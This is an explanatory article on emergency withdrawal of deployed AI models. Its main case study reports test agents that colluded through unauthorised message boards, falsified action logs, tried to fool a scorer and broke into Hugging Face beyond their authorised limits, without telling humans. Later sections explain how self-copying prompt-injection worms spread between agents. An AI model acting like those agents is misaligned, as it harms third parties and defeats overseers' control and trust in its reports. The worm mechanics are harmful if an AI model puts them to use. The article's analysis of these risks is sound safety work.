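# Threats that could force the emergency withdrawal of an AI system

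## What withdrawing an AI system means and what might call for it

Withdrawing an AI system means taking a model that people already use out of service, for some or all of them, and often replacing it with an older or weaker one. Companies routinely retire old models, but an emergency withdrawal happens within hours or days, because an incident has made it safer to switch the model off than leave it running. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI pulled a GPT-4o update that had made its chatbot, ChatGPT, flatter users. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users by the company's count, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). In June 2026 its rival Anthropic disabled two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer after an order from the US government, as Sekulich (2026) reported for the BBC in *Anthropic suspends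 new AI tools over US government security concerns*.

Withdrawing a model differs from withholding one that the public does not yet use. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, citing safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The public lost nothing it already relied on. Withdrawal is difficult mostly because it breaks things that worked the day before.

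### One set of weights, many instances

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until calculations with them produce useful text. To answer a request, a computer uses the weights and the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The largest models do not fit on one chip. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company spreads each of its models over tens of chips or more.

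The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send their requests there. The provider runs many copies of the same weights in parallel, and each running copy, with its own conversation or task, is called an instance. Some users reach an instance through an app or a website. Others use one without noticing, because a company has connected its own product to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. The same weights may therefore process both a student's essay and a bank's fraud check. Anthropic sells access to Claude through its own API and through the cloud services of Amazon and Google, and Claude runs on three different makes of chip.

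According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Act treats a model as a component, essentially a set of weights, and a system as a particular set-up that puts the model to some use. Many systems can therefore contain the same model. A hospital can switch off its own dosing assistant without affecting other products, but if the provider withdraws the underlying model, every product that depends on it stops or changes.

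A fault in the weights reaches every user at once because all instances calculate from the same numbers. It may not show in every answer, since a flaw in how the model handles drug names won't affect answers about football. But the fault remains even if accounts are closed or a user starts a new conversation.

An update in October 2026 shows how many people a single change can reach. OpenAI replaced one version of GPT-6 Luna with another for everyone who used ChatGPT on the free plan, on the Go plan or without logging in. Plus and Pro subscribers also got the new version, as the fallback for when they use up their messages with a stronger model. Infobae reported that the new version made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six measures in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI published that result on the day of the update, so this was a trade-off rather than an accident, but an accidental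 flaw would have reached the same users.

Two things can reduce the need for an emergency withdrawal. Providers can catch faults that show early by trying a change on a small "canary" group before releasing it to everyone, though this misses faults that take longer to appear. Many faults are also in the software around the weights. In August 2025 Anthropic found that it was sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer texts, though the weights themselves were sound. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, but never more than 0.18% on Amazon's service.

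Central control also gives the provider a way to shut off a model. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post from November 2026, describes one that the company built for its research computers. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains how it works. A research job, such as a test of a new model, registers with a central service and receives an identity number. The job attaches that number to every request it sends to an inference engine, the software that runs the model on its chips, and the engine checks with the central service before answering. Once a person or a monitoring system has marked the job as stopped, its code keeps running and sending requests, but the engine refuses them. The stop takes up to 35 seconds because recent permissions are stored to reduce traffic to the central service. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reported that OpenAI already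 had other ways to take down a model in its public service.

So stopping a system can be quick, but noticing the trouble, deciding what to do and finding a replacement are likely to take longer. A provider that sells through partners also has to act on more than one platform. Anthropic began releasing its fix for the misdirected requests on 4 September 2025. The fix had reached all of Anthropic's own platform and Google's by 16 September, and Amazon's by 18 September. A company would presumably switch off a dangerous model faster than it would fix one that performs poorly, but it would still have to deal with each partner's platform separately.

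None of this works for an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The Chinese company DeepSeek offers its models both through its own servers and as downloadable weights. When its web service and API partly failed one evening in October 2026, International Business Times' *DeepSeek Down?* pointed out that the fault could also affect businesses that had built on the API. Businesses that ran downloaded weights on their own machines did not need DeepSeek's servers. If DeepSeek deliberately withdrew a model, it could close its own service, but every downloaded copy would go on working.

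### Scher's proposal for a safe fallback

In 2024 Aaron Scher, who writes on AI governance, proposed that regulators require providers to prepare for emergency withdrawal. The proposal was partly a response to an incident a few weeks earlier, when OpenAI's GPT-4 started producing nonsense and the company took about seven hours to fix it. Scher thought such a delay was tolerable for a start-up but unacceptable for a supplier to critical services. He also warned that he had spent only about fifteen hours on the idea.

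Scher imagined a world, still some way off when he wrote, in which AI systems watch card payments for fraud, control the doses that hospital patients receive and coordinate food supplies, mostly on servers that people control. Switching such a system off could cause deaths or millions of dollars in losses. Leaving it on during an incident could do more harm, for example if instances were trying to copy their own weights to computers outside the provider's control (self-exfiltration). The provider keeps much of the profit from staying online, while the damage from a catastrophe falls on society at large, so a provider left to itself will tend to switch off too late. Scher's remedy, which he called "safe fallback", was to make developers pay in advance to build and test a fallback, so that developers and governments find it easier to switch the system off in an emergency.

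The reasoning holds up, but while a tested fallback reduces the losses from withdrawal, the damage from delay still falls mostly on other people. Scher compared such a fallback with the backup power that hospitals must keep, but noted two differences. A generator starts because the mains have failed, whereas someone must choose to withdraw an AI system that may still be working well for most of its users. A generator also supplies the same electricity as the mains, while it is far from obvious what should replace an advanced AI model. Scher tentatively suggested a weaker model that has earned more trust.

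Scher named four threats that might set off a fallback. In the first, misaligned instances, meaning ones that pursue aims their developers or users did not intend, coordinate on the provider's own servers to seize control or copy themselves elsewhere. The second is a jailbreak or a backdoor that spreads widely and causes major failures. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent, and a backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a model, that appears only when a certain trigger is present. The third is a bug that badly damages a model's performance. The fourth is an attack in which people use AI systems to do harm that the provider cannot easily trace to a few users. Scher included the case of a weaker AI agent, running on somebody's own computer, that calls on a stronger hosted model for help.

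His worked example concerns the first threat. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5, so the names stand for any new model and its predecessor. Company X uses GPT-5, through the API, to watch for cyberattacks. OpenAI receives credible reports that instances of GPT-5 are colluding, or working together without their operators' authorisation, to launch an attack of their own. OpenAI notifies all customers that use GPT-5 for cyberdefence and immediately routes their requests to GPT-4, rewriting the prompts to suit the older model. As precautions, OpenAI makes its jailbreak detector more sensitive, and company X puts human security experts on call to watch alongside GPT-4. Depending on the threat, OpenAI may also move customers who use GPT-5 for other work. OpenAI restores GPT-5 once engineers have stopped the threat, analysed it and fixed the cause. OpenAI and its customers agreed and tested all these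 steps beforehand.

The withdrawal in this story is partial. It begins with the use in which a disloyal model could do the most harm, and it can widen. Everything after the "credible reports" depends on someone having recognised the collusion. Scher listed further difficulties. A jailbreak that works on the strong model may also work on the weaker one, in which case the fallback would not help. If several generations of models have come under suspicion, the last trustworthy one may be too old to do the job. Some services can be interrupted for hours, but a self-driving car cannot go without its model even for seconds, so for such uses the provider may have to keep the fallback model loaded on idle chips.

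### The range of responses

Replacing one model with another is only one of the possible responses. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) adapted cybersecurity incident response to give AI developers a range of options for restricting a model. They covered only models whose developer controls access, because they judged the same restrictions largely unenforceable for open models.

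The mildest measures restrict who can use the system. A provider can close the account of someone it catches designing a pathogen, or shut out a whole group, as OpenAI once did when it blocked access from Italy. It can also admit only approved customers. Rate limits are the next step up. In one hypothetical case, journalists find that opposition forces are using agents built on "Model A" to destabilise the government of a small country. (An agent is an AI system that uses tools over many steps, for example to run code or send messages.) It emerges separately that a worldwide network of these agents is hunting for trade secrets about US computer chips, and nobody knows who prompted it. The developer caps prompts per hour for everyone except a few approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. The cap stays until the culprits are found, which takes several months.

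A developer can also take away some of a model's abilities. It can filter out answers that look like malicious code or the genome of a virus, or cut off the model's access to tools, so that an agent that used to browse the web can only answer questions. Alternatively, it can restrict how the model is used, for example by barring it from self-driving cars while still letting people draft letters with it.

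O'Brien and colleagues treat rollback, the return to the last version that worked, as something to arrange in advance with customers who cannot go without service, rather than as a separate option. In their example, a user has demonstrably designed a dangerous new pathogen with the model's help. The developer keeps the current model available only to safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. A rollback can also be much smaller in scope. In September 2025 Anthropic undid a faulty server setting that had occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, but left the model itself in place.

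Suspension takes the model away from everyone. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its abusive output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. A second invented case shows why a developer might cut off even its approved customers. Attackers, helped by a leaked model that is also good at hacking, have learned to get past the filters on "Model C" faster than its developer can fix them. The developer decides against keeping the service open for approved accounts because the attackers could break into those accounts and continue from there.

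Beyond suspension, a developer can cut the power to the machines, promise not to bring the model back until independent reviewers agree, or destroy it by deleting the weights and everything that goes with them. Destruction would suit a model that turned out to seek power whenever it had access to outside resources and that nobody could repair. Every partner with a copy of the weights must delete it too.

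A developer can combine these measures and need not apply them in order of severity. The evidence behind the menu is weak. Its detailed cases are invented, and its two examples of a whole model coming off the market, Tay and Galactica, were products so new that hardly anyone depended on them. O'Brien and colleagues recognized this and worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw a model once many other products relied on it.

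### Two questions to put to any threat

To choose among these options, a provider needs to know what kind of problem it has. It can largely determine this by answering two questions.

If the cause of a fault lies in something that all instances share, stopping individual instances achieves little, because the next ones will have the same fault. The weights are the obvious example, but instances can also share serving software, filters and the standing instructions that the provider places at the start of each conversation.

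If the provider can localise the harm, meaning trace it to particular accounts, instances or components, it need stop only those. Its ability to do so depends on what it can find out in the time it has, and in the first hours of an incident it often will not have traced the harm yet. In another of the invented cases of 2023, a single instance of a "Model D" causes trouble that appears in other customers' requests.

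One of these answers can favour withdrawing the model while the other favours a narrower response. Shared software caused Anthropic's misdirected requests, but the company could repair that one component and leave the model running. An attacker who spreads a job over a thousand accounts exploits no particular fault, but the provider has no short list of accounts to close. The case for withdrawing the whole model is strongest when all instances share the cause and the provider cannot localise the harm. It is weakest when one customer is misusing a model that otherwise works as it should. Scher's four threats fall near or between these two cases.

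| Threat | Does the cause lie in something all instances share? | Can the provider localise the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned instances acting together | Probably, if the tendency comes from training; less so if it arises from one task or one channel between agents | Only if the provider can tell which instances take part, and they may hide it |
| Jailbreak or backdoor that spreads | The weakness to a jailbreak usually is shared, though the harmful input comes from outside; a backdoor sits in the weights | A jailbreak, perhaps, while few agents have met it; a backdoor, only once someone has found the trigger |
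| Bug with no attacker | Yes, if it is in the weights or in common software; no, if it is in one group of servers | Often, to a recent change that engineers can undo |
| AI-assisted attack by untraceable users | No fault as such; what all instances share is the ability that the attackers exploit | Not easily, by definition |

In the last row, unlike the others, the model may be working as its makers intended. Withdrawing it would take a working tool from every honest user to keep it from a few attackers, who may be able to switch to another model.

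## Instances of one model acting together against instructions

The first threat in Scher's *Idea: safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* is that misaligned instances of a model could coordinate to take over or escape. Part of this scenario happened in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nearly all of the agents were instances of one model, and they coordinated over an unauthorised message board.

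### Why copies of one model might act together

Copies of a model can behave alike without any contact because they run on the same weights, so whatever training has made likely in one instance is likely in all of them. If a model tends to look for a workaround when it cannot solve a task honestly, a thousand instances given impossible tasks will look for workarounds, and many will try the same one. An observer might mistake this for a conspiracy, even if no instance had seen any sign of another. A small flaw in training can produce such a shared tendency. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports that contaminating 1–5% of the training data was enough to make models dishonest on unrelated subjects too.

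Instances that can communicate can share discoveries and divide up work. Two agents in separate sealed environments can communicate if both can write to the same file store, even if nobody built it for messages. Copies of a model may also need little explanation from each other. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the Hugging Face attack for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that research AI risks. They noticed that agents could immediately act on messages that seemed far too cryptic to follow. They suggested that the agents shared much of their context because they were instances of the same or similar models with similar tasks.

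In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI attributed the instances' willingness to work on each other's tasks to training. The company trains its leading models to delegate work to other agents through an official collaboration tool, and rewards them for working together. In rare cases during training, agents left notes in shared infrastructure, often as an aid to memory or to test a system. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not alone and began to exchange information in the same place. Training then reinforced this behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly constant, but that the more serious kind, such as passing on data that other agents should not have had, had risen sharply. The explanation is plausible, but it is OpenAI's account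 of its own training, and Wijk and colleagues had no remit to check it.

What a provider should switch off depends on whether instances are communicating or just behaving alike. Closing the channel may stop instances that depend on each other's messages, but it does little about a tendency that each instance has separately. In July, agents were both communicating and acting alike independently. Agents set up one message board, and about five hours later another agent, unaware of the first board, set up a second that became far more popular. Two agents also appear to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. If OpenAI had found and deleted either board, other agents might well have built a third.

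### What collusion does to trust in the other instances

When a customer misuses a model, the provider can close that account and continue to trust the model elsewhere. Collusion between instances makes this harder, because one instance's behavior is evidence about every other instance with the same weights. An instance that has behaved well may never have found a channel for communicating with others, or never had a task hard enough to make it look for one. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began. Over 90% of them joined the attack, though some perhaps only briefly.

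The same doubt applies to AI used in investigations. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, although instances of Sol had taken part in the attack. Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The Sol instance that summarised the episode did not say explicitly that this was deceptive. The investigators never caught Sol lying, but they could not rule it out.

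Collusion among some instances does not prove that every copy of a model is equally dangerous in every setting. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but only about 1,200 took part on the board. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea. OpenAI also reported preliminary experiments in which models became over a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. However, the company measured this reduction after the event, with a test it had built for the purpose. The result supports trusting a copy only under those conditions and only while the surrounding safeguards hold.

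Deliberate tests would be a better basis for such judgements than accidents. Liu and colleagues list collusion as one of seven areas of serious risk, but their February 2026 update retested models in only five, which did not include collusion. They also define collusion more narrowly than Scher's threat, as several agents using deception, such as impersonation, to take money or sensitive information from a target illegally. A test based on that definition would measure whether agents can commit fraud together, which they might do on a criminal's orders, and not whether they would turn against their own operators. The update did examine agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and concluded that their interaction there may not make them less safe. That is mildly reassuring about agents that only talk to each other, but not about agents under pressure to pass impossible tests.

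### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent must use a specified flaw in a target program to retrieve a "flag", a hidden piece of data that proves the attack worked. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from helping with dangerous hacking. It ran the agents in sandboxes (sealed environments) that had no direct access to the internet, but the agents could fetch the software packages they needed from an internal store that they all shared.

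Many of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and the ExploitGym paper estimates that in 30–40% of tasks the specified flaw cannot yield the flag. Agents given such tasks and a large computing budget kept trying and increasingly used forbidden methods. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

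The first signs had appeared in training two months earlier. On 12 May an agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a note in the package store asking for it. The next day other agents began to find such notes and add their own. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and around then an internal team noticed the notes and some of the forbidden internet access.

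OpenAI had another chance in late June. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the store, and a security alert the next day led staff to an ExploitGym run. They found that its agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' traffic eventually overloaded the store, which failed late on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered that agents had taken over the store, so it took the store offline and blocked the flaws it had found. It started a fresh copy on 6 July, which wiped the old message board, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

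Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to notice or act on several warnings. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or see why it mattered. They treated the episode as a fault in one shared component and repaired it. The component did have faults, but the model that would lead the attack had trained during the weeks when agents could use the store to exchange messages and reach the internet. Replacing the store with an empty one did not change the model's weights, and once the tests resumed, its instances took about a day to find a new way to exchange messages and reach the internet.

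### From a message board to an attack

That model was an internal research prototype about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for work with other agents, among other things, and never intended to release it. The investigators estimated that it supplied about 95% of the agents in the attack and that Sol supplied the rest.

The main message board began on 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. It had noticed that many other agents were using the same package store and realised that it could leave them messages in folder names. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

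Within hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could calculate its own flag without attacking anything. They hesitated to submit these flags because they inferred from the published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would also examine the record of their actions and reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified flaw. OpenAI had no such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got a perfect score just by submitting the calculated flags.

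Instead, the agents tried to deceive a check that did not exist. The agent that had started the board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the new agent became a coordinator. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the recipients often delegated parts of them to others. Some agents tried to replace the target programs with versions they could break into, while others worked on falsifying the record of their actions or interfering with the scoring. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified entries, in which an agent seemed to run one command but ran another, or got a false result. All the falsified entries that the investigators found were small trials.

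Agents organised themselves in a rough way, claiming ownership of a piece of work, asking others to hold off, and allowing time for vetoes. In one team, an owner went silent after its file disappeared. A teammate announced a countdown, heard no objection and put up a replacement, and the owner later thanked it. The system could also break down. One agent allowed only about forty seconds for objections to a risky plan, received none, and went ahead. On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign important messages cryptographically so that others could check who sent them.

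Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing. An agent could help the group find out how the scorer worked by leaving behind a script that would send information to the board when the scorer ran. The agent stopped running when it submitted its task, so it would never see the result, and a faulty script could make the agent fail. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents whose budgets were nearly used up and persuade them to take such risks. One recruit still had a very large budget but believed it had already spoiled its record. It reasoned that its prospects were probably near zero, so sacrificing itself was rational. The investigators concluded that work like this let the group reach some milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They saw no sign that the group found a general way to fool the scorer.

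The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose internal files. After another agent reproduced the method and posted it, hundreds of agents dropped their other work. That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and coordinators began assigning the others to different parts of the attack. By then, about 60% of the board's traffic concerned Hugging Face.

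OpenAI calculated that the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code in one part of one system to having administrator access across several. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained data from private datasets. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven of the most important coordinators had gone. Wijk and colleagues did not learn why, but suspected that some outside process had ended the agents' runs. The attack continued at a lower level until Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

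### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

Meanwhile, on 19 July, instances of a different internal model at OpenAI found keys and code that the earlier activity had left in the package store. They used these to regain administrator rights, then took control of part of the research infrastructure. OpenAI's security monitoring picked up unusual activity at 12:03 UTC that day, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. Overnight, staff disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

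On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which confirmed it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found OpenAI's machines in its own investigation. OpenAI made its role public the next day, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it did not disclose the message board until a conference talk on 5 August.

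A prepared fallback would have made no difference to Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until a week after the attack had ended. OpenAI has since extended the automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning, and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Nobody outside the company has publicly confirmed this. In June, the alert did arrive, but staff let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most serious alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

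### What the agents were after

Most of the evidence about motive comes from the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked. At first it seemed that the agents had wanted answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for material to help them pass ExploitGym, and OpenAI's August report still describes them as looking for solutions online.

Wijk and colleagues came to a different view after having an AI classify the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer (its source code, information about it or direct access to it), and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. When the AI had to pick a main motive, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues had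 no time to check these labels in detail, but their view fits what the agents already knew. Many had concluded that their tasks were impossible, and they could calculate their flags, so they needed a way to make a flag look honestly earned more than they needed an answer.

On either reading, the agents wanted to pass a test and had no interest in damaging Hugging Face. This does not mean they mistook the attack for part of the test, since their instructions limited each agent to one specified flaw and many wrote that Hugging Face was outside what the user had authorised. One agent reasoned that the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part, so it should continue. A scan of all the transcripts found three to six agents that had considered telling a human what was going on, but none of them did. The agents often tried to get past automated security checks, but rarely wrote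 about hiding from people.

Loyalty to other agents also played a part. The AI found a wish to help peers or strengthen the group in 21 of the 100 cases, and direct assignments from other agents in 25. Some agents may have taken those assignments for legitimate instructions. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain situations, but the investigation did not cover whether that explains their obedience. OpenAI set the period investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and removed some details to protect its intellectual property. Wijk and colleagues stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

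### Whether this was collusion in Scher's sense

There is a strong case that instances of one model acted together against instructions in the Hugging Face incident. The agents ran on OpenAI's servers and worked together through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised, to pursue something their instructions ruled out. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called their actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The agents divided up the work, falsified records and took control of other people's computers. They also showed an interest in power that went beyond any one task. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 66 were interested in shared infrastructure or credentials in general, and some wrote that broader capabilities would be useful to the group.

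But Scher was describing AIs that coordinate to take over or to copy themselves elsewhere, and neither seems to have been the aim here. OpenAI's report mentions no attempt by the agents to copy the model's weights. They sought access because it might help them pass a test. OpenAI also described the episode as a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other instances away from their goals. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the usual safeguards, and the model that did most of the work was never in public use.

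So the attack was collusion, because the instances worked together in a way that their operators had not authorised, but it was not an attempted takeover. That difference offers limited reassurance to someone deciding whether to switch a model off, because the victim loses its private data whatever the intruder's motive. The same methods would also work equally well for a worse purpose, and nobody has weeks to study the agents' reasoning during an incident. Motive matters more afterwards, when the provider decides whether the model is safe to use again. Better training may correct misbehaviour caused by impossible tasks and a reward for cheating, but there would be much less reason to trust a retrained version if the instances had sought control for its own sake.

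We can learn less from the attack about withdrawing a model from public use. A developer can stop a test without customers noticing, and OpenAI said that the incident had not affected the availability of its products. GPT-5.6 Sol was a harder case because it already had public users. Instances of Sol with reduced safeguards made up about 5% of the attackers, and one of them repeated the break-in on another Hugging Face server. The public version remained in service. That was reasonable on the available evidence, because Sol played a small part and the public version's filters would probably have blocked many of the actions involved. However, this conclusion depends heavily on those filters, which Wijk and colleagues were not asked to assess.

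### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI widened its response as it learned more. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym and cut off its research sandboxes from the package store. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything running on the family of research models behind the attack and had locked away their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main research model and any models derived from it. On 29 July staff found and shut down another version, which had been receiving little traffic and which the earlier shutdown had missed.

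It took five days to get from stopping a test to stopping the model. That may be excusable for a prototype with a handful of internal users, but a larger withdrawal could also miss a version, because a provider can only switch off the copies and derivatives it knows about. Agents also left keys and code in the package store, and a different model used them days after the main group had stopped. A provider that withdraws a model therefore also has to remove what its instances leave behind.

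In August, OpenAI extended the restrictions to models it intended to release. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for success, and the research model had learned to cheat and communicate without authorisation during this stage. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

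A second pause followed in September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot questions, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), instead linked the decision to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident of its additional safeguards.

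OpenAI's customers kept the models they already had during both pauses, so neither was a withdrawal. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, after it failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests, was not a withdrawal either. OpenAI gave up time and perhaps future sales, a real sacrifice for a company with close competitors. But its readiness to pause training is weak evidence that it would withdraw a model its customers depended on.

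### Other escapes from testing in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face was one of many incidents in which agents exceeded their limits. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did something their users had not wanted, escaped from a test or made up results. Most public information about these cases covers what the agents did, and METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models and study their training data to find out why they did it.

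An AI instance can escape without coordinating with others. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure at the end of July that two of its Claude models and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up wrongly. With a mistake of that kind, a single capable instance can do serious harm. The incident that triggered OpenAI's September pause also involved one agent and an outside chatbot, with no report of other instances helping the agent. In such a case the provider can close the gap and stop the run without assuming that a hidden group of instances is acting together, but it still has to ask whether other instances would exploit the next gap they found.

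Several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models in the July attack had tended to create and use improvised message boards since at least May. Other companies' agents have also used them, according to reports on other incidents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that laboratories can no longer guarantee, with current systems, that they could prevent a repeat. Researchers told the outlet that better security alone would not be enough as agents become more capable.

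## Jailbreaks that spread from one AI agent to another

Scher's second threat includes a case in which an attacker writes an instruction that makes an agent do something harmful and also copy the instruction to other agents. The agents pass it on only because the text tells them to, whereas the agents in the July attack passed messages to each other because they were trying to pass a test. Researchers call such an instruction an infectious jailbreak or a jailbreak worm, after the computer worms that have copied themselves between machines since the 1970s. It exists only in the material that agents read and write, unlike a backdoor, which is stored in a model's weights.

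### The four steps of the cycle

A jailbreak worm relies on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system processes. A language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and other text, such as an incoming email, as one continuous input, and it cannot reliably identify which parts it should follow.

The cycle begins when an agent reads text or an image containing the injected instruction. The agent obeys, which may mean leaking private data or running a command. Obeying also involves saving the instruction in its memory or copying it into something it produces, such as an email or a shared file. When another agent reads that output, the cycle starts again. The attacker therefore has to get a worm in front of only one agent, instead of every agent he wants to reach, as with an ordinary injection.

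If an operator restarts an infected agent without its stored memory, the new instance is clean, but it has the same weakness and may well become infected again when it next reads the jailbreak text.

### Three experiments from 2024

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a worm for email assistants and named it Morris II, after the first internet worm, released in 1988. One version attacked an assistant that looks up old emails for context before it drafts a reply (retrieval-augmented generation). The infected email goes into the store of old emails. When the assistant later answers somebody else, it may retrieve that email, obey the instruction in it, and write a reply that contains both private data and a copy of the instruction. A second version used an image attachment and spread faster, because the model's answer to the image immediately determined whether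 the assistant forwarded the message.

The worm worked without anyone clicking on anything, but only because the assistant automatically stored and processed whatever arrived. Cohen and colleagues wrote the assistant themselves instead of using an existing product, so as not to release a worm. They ran it on virtual machines on their laptops, using their own emails, and later tested the worm on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), about one in five messages from an infected assistant compromised another assistant in one of their set-ups.

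In the revised version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues added a filter called the Virtual Donkey. It caught every worm they tried, including some unlike those they had designed it for, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. That is impressive for a laboratory filter, but at that rate a service handling a million messages a day would block about 15,000 legitimate ones.

Companies often link several agents in a chain where only the first reads outside material, but a prompt injection can still spread to the others. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested chains in which one agent read a document, email or web page and others summarised, edited or rewrote the result. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, an injection that did not copy itself rarely got past the second agent. A self-copying injection could reach every agent, although it succeeded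 about 20% less often than when all the agents shared a full history. In longer chains with a shared history, however, the non-copying injection was better at stealing data, probably because each agent had one fewer task to get wrong.

Lee and Tiwari found OpenAI's GPT-4o easier to infect than its weaker predecessor, GPT-3.5. When an attack on GPT-4o failed, the model had usually ignored the malicious instruction. GPT-3.5 ignored far fewer of these instructions, but it more often did nothing or made a mistake. A more capable model may therefore be better both at spotting a worm and at spreading one it fails to spot. The study compared only two models, both now long out of date, so it does not show which effect is larger today.

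Lee and Tiwari also simulated a small town of 10 to 50 agents that met in random pairs. One infected agent was enough to infect a whole town of 10 in about five turns, and a town of 50 in about eleven. The agents recalled only the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency, and the injected text included a way of raising its own importance score. Without this, the agents soon stopped recalling the text and the outbreak died out.

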